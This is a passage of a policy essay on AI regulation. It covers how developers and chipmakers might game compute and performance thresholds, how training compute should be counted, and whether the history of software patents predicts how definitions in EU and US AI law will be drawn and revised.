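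Harned describes other research that could weaken thresholds without anyone trying to evade them. In one experiment, researchers combined six freely available language models and outscored GPT-4o on a test of how well a model follows instructions, without training a new large model. In another, researchers replaced the most demanding calculation in a language model and cut memory use during training by up to 90%. They tried this only on models of up to about three billion parameters, so it might not work for the largest ones.

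If developers were deliberately avoiding the EU's threshold, there should be unusually many models just below 10²⁵ and unusually few just above it. Economists look for this kind of bunching around tax thresholds. It would be hard to see here because outsiders have to estimate the compute of most models. Even errors of 30%, which the European Commission accepts in developers' own estimates, could make models at 9.5 × 10²⁴ appear anywhere from 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵. Kumar and Manning's forecast does not help either, because it is based on models from before the AI Act became law.

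Disputes over classification could also be evidence, but developers raise them in their notifications to the Commission, which may never become public.

Gaming of training thresholds is therefore still a prediction. Nvidia's behaviour makes it plausible, but AI developers have different incentives. Without the A800, Nvidia would have lost sales of its best chips in a very large market. A developer that stays below 10²⁵ avoids some duties but may end up with a weaker model. Companies are probably most tempted when they can reach the capability they want with slightly less compute than the threshold.

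### What belongs in the count

The figure for a model's training compute depends on what the developer includes. For example, a chip has to keep intermediate results in memory until it uses them to adjust the weights, but engineers may save memory by having it discard these results and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them adds about two operations per parameter for each token, which raises the total from the usual 6*ND* to 8*ND*. If Developer A trained its model this way, counting the recalculation would raise its figure from 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations to 1.2 × 10²⁵ and take it over the EU's threshold.

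A count can also leave out larger pieces of work. In distillation, developers train one model partly on the answers of another, called the "teacher". The new model can be nearly as capable as its teacher, but a count of its own training alone would omit everything that went into the teacher. A count could also omit earlier versions of a model that developers discarded, or the use of other models to write or select its training data.

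Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 as an example of myopic accounting. DeepSeek reported a training cost of less than $6 million, which did not include the development of a model in its R1 series that V3 had partly learned from. DeepSeek disclosed that the figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The example shows how low a narrow figure can be, but not that DeepSeek was avoiding a law.

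To limit such omissions, Casper and colleagues propose seven principles:

1. Count all the computation and technical costs of developing a model, including teacher models and discarded versions.
2. Leave out free, openly available models and data from other organisations.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from the training data.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are not practical.
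5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, either of which can trigger the rule.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly.

The second principle needs an exception because a developer could publish a half-finished model and then treat it as a free resource. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months. They recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute because the two can diverge. Text written by a model takes a lot of computation but costs less than text written by people, which takes none.

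Suppose a developer's records show the following work.

| Work | Operations | Count it? |
|---|---|---|
| final training run | 6 × 10²⁴ | yes |
| writing training text with another of its models | 2 × 10²⁴ | yes |
| two versions that it abandoned | 3 × 10²⁴ | yes |
| training the model to refuse criminal requests | 2 × 10²³ | no, if this adds no capability |
| training a free model, by a university, that helped to sort the data | unknown | no |

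The final run alone is well below 10²⁵, but under the seven principles the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, takes a narrower approach. Casper and colleagues say its guidelines would leave out recalculated results and discarded versions, and they think these exclusions would create loopholes. The forum's members would benefit from a narrower count, but there is also a reasonable argument for leaving out some of this work. Regulators use compute as a rough guide to what a model can do, and a broad count, though harder to game, can be a worse guide because an abandoned version may have added nothing to the final one. Two developers could produce identical models and report different totals because one made more mistakes.

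The exemption for safety work could also cause disputes, since training a model to follow instructions more carefully may make it both safer and more useful. Casper and colleagues would require developers to justify each exemption in the itemised report, but accept that some grey areas will remain.

The EU's count is already fairly broad. Under the AI Act's recitals, it includes work meant to improve a model before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

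### Figures that only the developer knows

A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, and the January 2026 policy requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample of each shipment to China before it leaves the United States. Nobody can test a finished model in the same way, because its weights show how many parameters it has but not how many tokens it trained on or how many versions the developer discarded.

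Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that neither the EU's threshold nor President Biden's revoked order came with an independent technical way to check developers' figures. An itemised report would help an auditor find inconsistencies, but the auditor would still start from the developer's own records.

Ansari reviews twenty ways hardware could help. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, but each company sees only its own customers, and developers with their own data centres do not appear in the records. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It was 95% accurate in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise what they are doing.

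A counter inside each chip would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, but engineers built them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against deliberate tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough. Regulators who started in 2026 would be unlikely to have enough of them before late 2031.

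### Compliance or evasion

Nvidia's defenders can say that it complied with the rule. BIS published two limits, and Nvidia made chips that fell short of at least one. Companies have to be able to rely on published limits, and BIS had not tried to stop all sales. It wrote in 2023 that it wanted its controls to be as focused as possible. If it had wanted to keep chips like the A800 out of China, it could have set a lower limit.

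This is a good answer to anyone who accuses Nvidia of breaking the law, but whether the limit worked depends on how much of the restricted ability the new chips kept. The A800 kept nearly all of it. The H800 lost more than half of the H100's interconnect speed, but DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that hid much of the delay and trained a very capable model on H800s. Although both chips were legal, they fit the usual meaning of gaming a rule.

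The H20 is a better example for defending numerical limits. A Chinese company would need about 6,700 H20s to match the processing performance of 1,000 H100s, and would have to pay for the extra electricity and space. The 2023 limits therefore made training much more expensive for anyone who obeyed them, as BIS wanted. They did much less to stop companies from running models, and CSET expected them to increase the pressure on Chinese companies to find domestic alternatives.

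The same reasoning applies to a developer that trains a smaller model to stay below 10²⁵. If the model is less capable as a result, the threshold has reduced the risk without an official having to examine anything. But the threshold has missed the model if better methods make it as capable as a larger one, whatever the developer's motives.

BIS has found one way to stop companies from designing products to fit a new limit. Its January 2026 policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip for China with a TPP of 20,999 and expect the same treatment. A law on advanced AI models cannot easily copy that condition, because such a law mainly concerns models that nobody has trained yet.

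## Whether the history of software patents predicts the course of AI rules

Lawyers have argued about software patents for more than fifty years, while most rules written specifically for AI date from 2023 or later. If the two disputes are alike, the history of software patents should give legislators some idea of what to expect. The table lists five developments in patent law, the prediction each suggests for AI rules, and how accurate that prediction has been so far.

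| Prediction from patent law | Result in AI rules since 2023 |
|---|---|
| Questions of kind will turn into questions of degree | borne out |
| Companies will argue about how to describe a product more than about what it does | borne out in New York City, too early to say in the EU |
| Lawmakers and officials will put off the hardest questions | borne out |
| Divided industries will fight over definitions for commercial advantage | borne out |
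| Agencies will write guidance because legislatures leave the line unsettled | partly contradicted |

Most of the predictions have held up, but anyone listing them now already knows what has happened in AI law, so a forecast made in 2020 would have been much better evidence.

### Testing the predictions

Patent applicants once had to show that a program turned a general-purpose computer into a new machine. Later they had to show that a patent would not tie up too much of an idea. The AI Act also starts with what sounds like a question of kind, whether a model has "significant generality", and the European Commission answered it with a threshold for training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the July 2025 guidelines, which set the threshold at 10²³ operations, with a working paper from months earlier that suggested 10²². Training a model with one billion parameters on five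 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²² operations, so such a model would have been above the draft threshold but is below the final one.

The EU's new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent also raises a question of degree, because it depends partly on whether a system has reasonable safeguards. According to the European Parliament and Council's recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A filter that is good enough in 2026 might therefore fall short in 2028. Patent judges never had a unit for measuring how much of an idea a patent keeps others from using, and regulators have none for the adequacy of safeguards. They do have a unit for compute, so questions of degree may cause less trouble in rules based on compute.

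The prediction about descriptions fits New York City, where an employer's account of how it weighs a score can keep its hiring tool outside the law. In the EU, the 2026 amendment made the provider's stated purpose more important for safety components. A component now counts if it "fulfils a safety function", which, under the recitals, depends on the purpose the provider gives it. Suppose a company sells software that controls how fast a lift's doors close. The software is a safety component if the company says it protects passengers from the doors, but it may not be if the company says it shortens waiting times. The European Parliament and Council also included any software whose failure would endanger people, whatever its stated purpose, and an inspector can check that by testing the doors. The high-risk duties for such products start only in August 2028, so nobody knows yet how often the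 provider's description will decide whether software counts as a safety component.

Even a compute count depends partly on what a company describes as training. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission not to count the compute used to write artificial training text. It argued that developers rarely use all of this text in the final training run and cannot work out how much compute went into the part they keep. In the earlier example, the developer's full count was 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Leaving out the 2 × 10²⁴ used for artificial text would reduce it to 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold.

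European patent practice and EU AI law both postpone decisions. Patent examiners let nearly every software claim past the first test and ask later whether it is technical. In the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, EU lawmakers told the Commission to decide by August 2027 which duties a manufacturer may skip because another product safety law already gives equal protection. They also moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the law on machinery, and left the Commission to write the detailed requirements, which must apply by August 2028. According to the European Parliament's timeline, by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to begin work on general-purpose models.

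A patent examiner who postpones the hard question still has to answer it before granting the patent. But EU lawmakers have postponed parts of the rules, so a manufacturer may have to design a machine before anyone has written the requirements for it.

In the 1960s and 1970s, hardware makers and independent software firms each promoted the definition of software that suited their business. AI companies now do much the same. The 2025 submission to the Commission proposed raising the higher threshold to 10²⁶. It also proposed counting platforms that host other companies' models as suppliers of tools, which would leave the duties for a model with its original developer. According to the submission, the licence for Meta's Llama 4 is too restrictive for the Act's open-source exemption, while the MIT and Apache licences qualify.

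The German industry federation BDI has different priorities. In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, it asked lawmakers to take regulated industrial products out of the AI Act and to delay the rules for high-risk systems by at least 24 months. It also objected to rules that shift responsibility from model developers to companies that fine-tune or use their models. The 2026 amendment granted much of the first request for machinery makers and delayed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months, though this does not show that BDI's lobbying caused either change. The prediction drawn from software patents is correct but not very informative, because businesses fight over definitions in most areas of law.

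The history of software patents only partly predicts how guidance will be used in AI rules. Congress did not amend section 101 of the Patent Act while the patent office rewrote its instructions to examiners. The European Commission has likewise published guidelines on what counts as an AI system, a general-purpose model and a high-risk use. It also relies on voluntary codes. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed the code on telling people when they are dealing with AI.

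Legislatures have been far more active on AI than they were on software patents. The European Commission proposed amending the AI Act on 19 November 2025 (Frankfurt School, *Anhang zum Positionspapier*, 2026), and the presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed the result less than eight months later. Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect, and California, New York and Illinois wrote compute thresholds into their statutes. The US Congress fits the prediction better, since it has not yet passed a law on the most advanced models. Legislators probably move faster on AI because many voters worry about it, while few have heard of patent eligibility.

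### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Patent applicants want the law to cover their inventions, while most companies want regulators to leave their products alone. Both have the same reason to choose convenient words, which supports using the patent history as a guide to AI rules. But that history may understate the problem, because an examiner reads every patent application, while a company that considers itself outside an AI rule often submits nothing.

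The contrast also has exceptions. IBM argued against patents on programs when it feared other firms' claims. Some AI developers want to fall under a legal category, such as open source, because it carries exemptions.

Another difference is the number of cases. The US patent office makes hundreds of thousands of decisions a year, whereas Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* identifies only 33 publicly disclosed models above the EU's higher threshold. With so few models, officials can question every developer, and they don't need a rule that thousands of examiners will apply the same way.

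This advantage is limited to rules on the most advanced models, since a rule on hiring tools covers any employer that is hiring. The list may also get much longer. Kumar and Manning point out that their forecast leaves out companies that modify other developers' models, and some of those companies could also have duties. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) expects many more companies to produce frontier models if large pre-training runs stop being the main source of progress. A short list also gives officials few earlier decisions to learn from. A patent examiner who is unsure about a claim can look up hundreds of similar ones, while a Commission official deciding whether a model just above 10²⁵ has high-impact capabilities will find very few comparable cases.

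The most promising difference is that AI rules can rely on a quantity that can be measured. An auditor with the right records can check a count of operations, whereas courts in software patent cases have to judge how abstract an idea is, with no instrument to measure it. The 2025 industry submission objects that there is still no standard method for counting compute, but engineers could agree on one.

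Even when a law uses a good measurement, its limit can become outdated as technology improves. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives the example of American export controls on supercomputers. In the 1990s the government defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second, counted in millions. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

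A compute threshold for AI models could go out of date in the same way, or it could miss dangerous models if better training methods let them stay below it. People could not agree where the line was in patent law, whereas they can agree where a compute threshold is but may find after a few years that it no longer separates dangerous models from others.

### What a definition can use

Some definitions need updating less often than others. The Institute for Law & AI compares five kinds of criteria a law could use to identify the most advanced models.

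| Criterion | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| technical input | training took more than 10²⁶ operations | developers can estimate it before training | better methods make it out of date |
| capability | performs as well as a 10²⁶-operation model from 2024 | allows for better methods | hard to measure, and only after training |
| risk | could help a non-expert make a biological weapon | leaves out capable but harmless models | even harder to measure |
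| familiarity | regulators do not yet understand models like it | changes as regulators learn | someone has to decide what is familiar |
| deployment | has a very large number of users | shows how many people a fault could affect | reveals little about the danger by itself |

The familiarity criterion, which the institute calls "epistemic", has a precedent in American chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals manufactured in the United States, and it treats any other chemical as new and subject to extra control. A similar list for AI would drop models from the strictest category once officials understood them, so old models would not accumulate there as they do under a fixed compute threshold. Unlike a chemical, however, a model can change after it is listed, because users can give it new tools.

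The AI Act already makes limited use of deployment criteria. Bommasani and colleagues note that the Commission can consider whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model when deciding whether to designate it. But that number is known only after the model is released, which is too late to determine what precautions a developer should take during training.

How a law combines its criteria matters as much as which ones it chooses. President Biden's 2023 order described the models it covered by their capabilities and risks, but used a figure of 10²⁶ operations until the Commerce Department set detailed conditions. The California Senate's May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations *or* if developers could reasonably expect it to perform as well as such a model had in 2024. The final version dropped the capability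 test and covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million. (It had separate figures for fine-tuned models.)

Suppose developers train two models in 2027. Model X takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train but performs as well as a 10²⁶-operation model did in 2024. Model Y takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Y would cost $165 million at the earlier example's price of $11 million per 10²⁵ operations, or about $82 million if the price of computing has halved.

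| Definition | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, using its interim figure | not covered | covered |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | covered | covered |
| SB 1047, final version, if the state kept 10²⁶ | not covered | not covered |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | covered | covered |

The May version would have covered more models as training methods improved, while the final version would have covered fewer as computing became cheaper. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figure, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure.

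### Who can move the line

Whether a bad definition causes lasting trouble may depend mostly on who can correct it and how long that takes. In the United States, the rules on software patents were hard to correct quickly because Congress left the matter to judges, who have to wait for a suitable case.

| Who moves the line | What has to happen | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | a suitable case arrives and the justices accept it | 29 years between *Diehr* and *Bilski* |
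| US agency, by an ordinary rule | public comments, and White House review of important rules | several months to several years |
| BIS, by an interim rule | the agency publishes the rule and can take comments afterwards | one year from the 2022 chip limits to their replacement |
| EU Parliament and Council | both approve an amendment | under eight months for the 2026 amendment |
| European Commission, by delegated act | neither Parliament nor Council objects | three to six months after adoption |
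| European Commission, by guidelines | the Commission adopts them, without binding the courts | a few months for the 2025 guidelines |

American judges gained influence over AI rules in June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal judges had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

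The institute illustrates the change with a dispute about electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department interpreted this to mean motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of more than one horsepower was not small. In 2011 a federal court upheld the department's interpretation because the statute was ambiguous and the interpretation was reasonable. A court today would probably choose the better of the two interpretations.

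The same could happen with Model X. Suppose Congress passed a law with the May 2024 wording of SB 1047 without saying who should work out how much compute would match 2024 performance in later years. If an agency announced that the figure for 2027 was 3 × 10²⁵ operations, X's developer could sue, and a judge would have to decide whether the agency had the authority to set a figure at all. The agency would be in much the same position as the patent office, whose instructions on eligibility do not bind the courts. The patent history is a fairly good guide to what would follow if Congress regulated "frontier models" and left the details vague. It is a weaker guide to state laws such as California's, because *Loper Bright* concerns federal statutes.

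Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in *Loper Bright* warned that courts would "play a commanding role" in deciding which rules constrain AI. The institute thinks this somewhat overstates the effect, because Congress can still expressly tell an agency to define a term and keep the definition up to date. But legislators would have to foresee what will need updating. If they let an agency change only a compute threshold, the agency may be unable to switch to a capability test when compute stops being a useful measure.

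A broad grant of power has problems too. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The institute imagines a law that lets BIS set the "technical conditions" for licensing advanced models. BIS uses a compute threshold for ten years, until someone invents a kind of AI that needs little compute. If BIS then adds a capability test, a sceptical court might hold that Congress never clearly approved such a large extension. The related nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing over its power to legislate, is a smaller obstacle for now. The Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935, though some justices would like to strengthen it.

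Even an agency with clear authority usually has to publish a proposal, answer public comments and wait at least 30 days before a final rule takes effect. It can skip these steps for "good cause", and BIS waived the 30-day wait for part of its October 2023 chip rule. But Congress has exempted export controls from most of these requirements, so an agency that regulated hiring tools would find it much harder to skip them.

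Fast procedures also make it easier to loosen or abandon a rule. BIS abandoned its rule on exporting model weights within four months, and a developer that had spent those months preparing to comply might well have preferred a slower agency.

The European Commission has the clearest power to change a compute threshold. The Commission's *Article 51* page requires it to amend the figure of 10²⁵ "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and to add benchmarks and other indicators. It does this through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers given to it by a law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, the power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. *Article 97 exercise of the delegation* also gives either institution three months to block an individual act, and either can extend that period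 to six months.

Adopting a new threshold this way is quicker than passing a law, but perhaps only by a few months. The Commission proposed the wider amendment on 19 November 2025, and the amendment was ready in July 2026. If the Commission had adopted a new threshold on the day of the proposal, the threshold could have taken effect in February, or in May if one of the institutions had asked for more time.

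The Commission had not used the power by September 2026, more than two years after receiving it, although companies, two large member states and outside experts had asked for a new figure. Slow procedure can't be the main reason. The Commission may be waiting for better evidence or for agreement on a replacement, since raising the figure would release some developers from their duties and lowering it would impose them on others.

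Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers need to be able to replace a measure as well as change its value. The Commission can add capability benchmarks to its compute figure, which California's agency could not have done under the final version of SB 1047. But if the greatest risks came from systems that combine many small models, or from how a company uses AI internally, a delegated act on thresholds would probably not be enough, and the Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act again.
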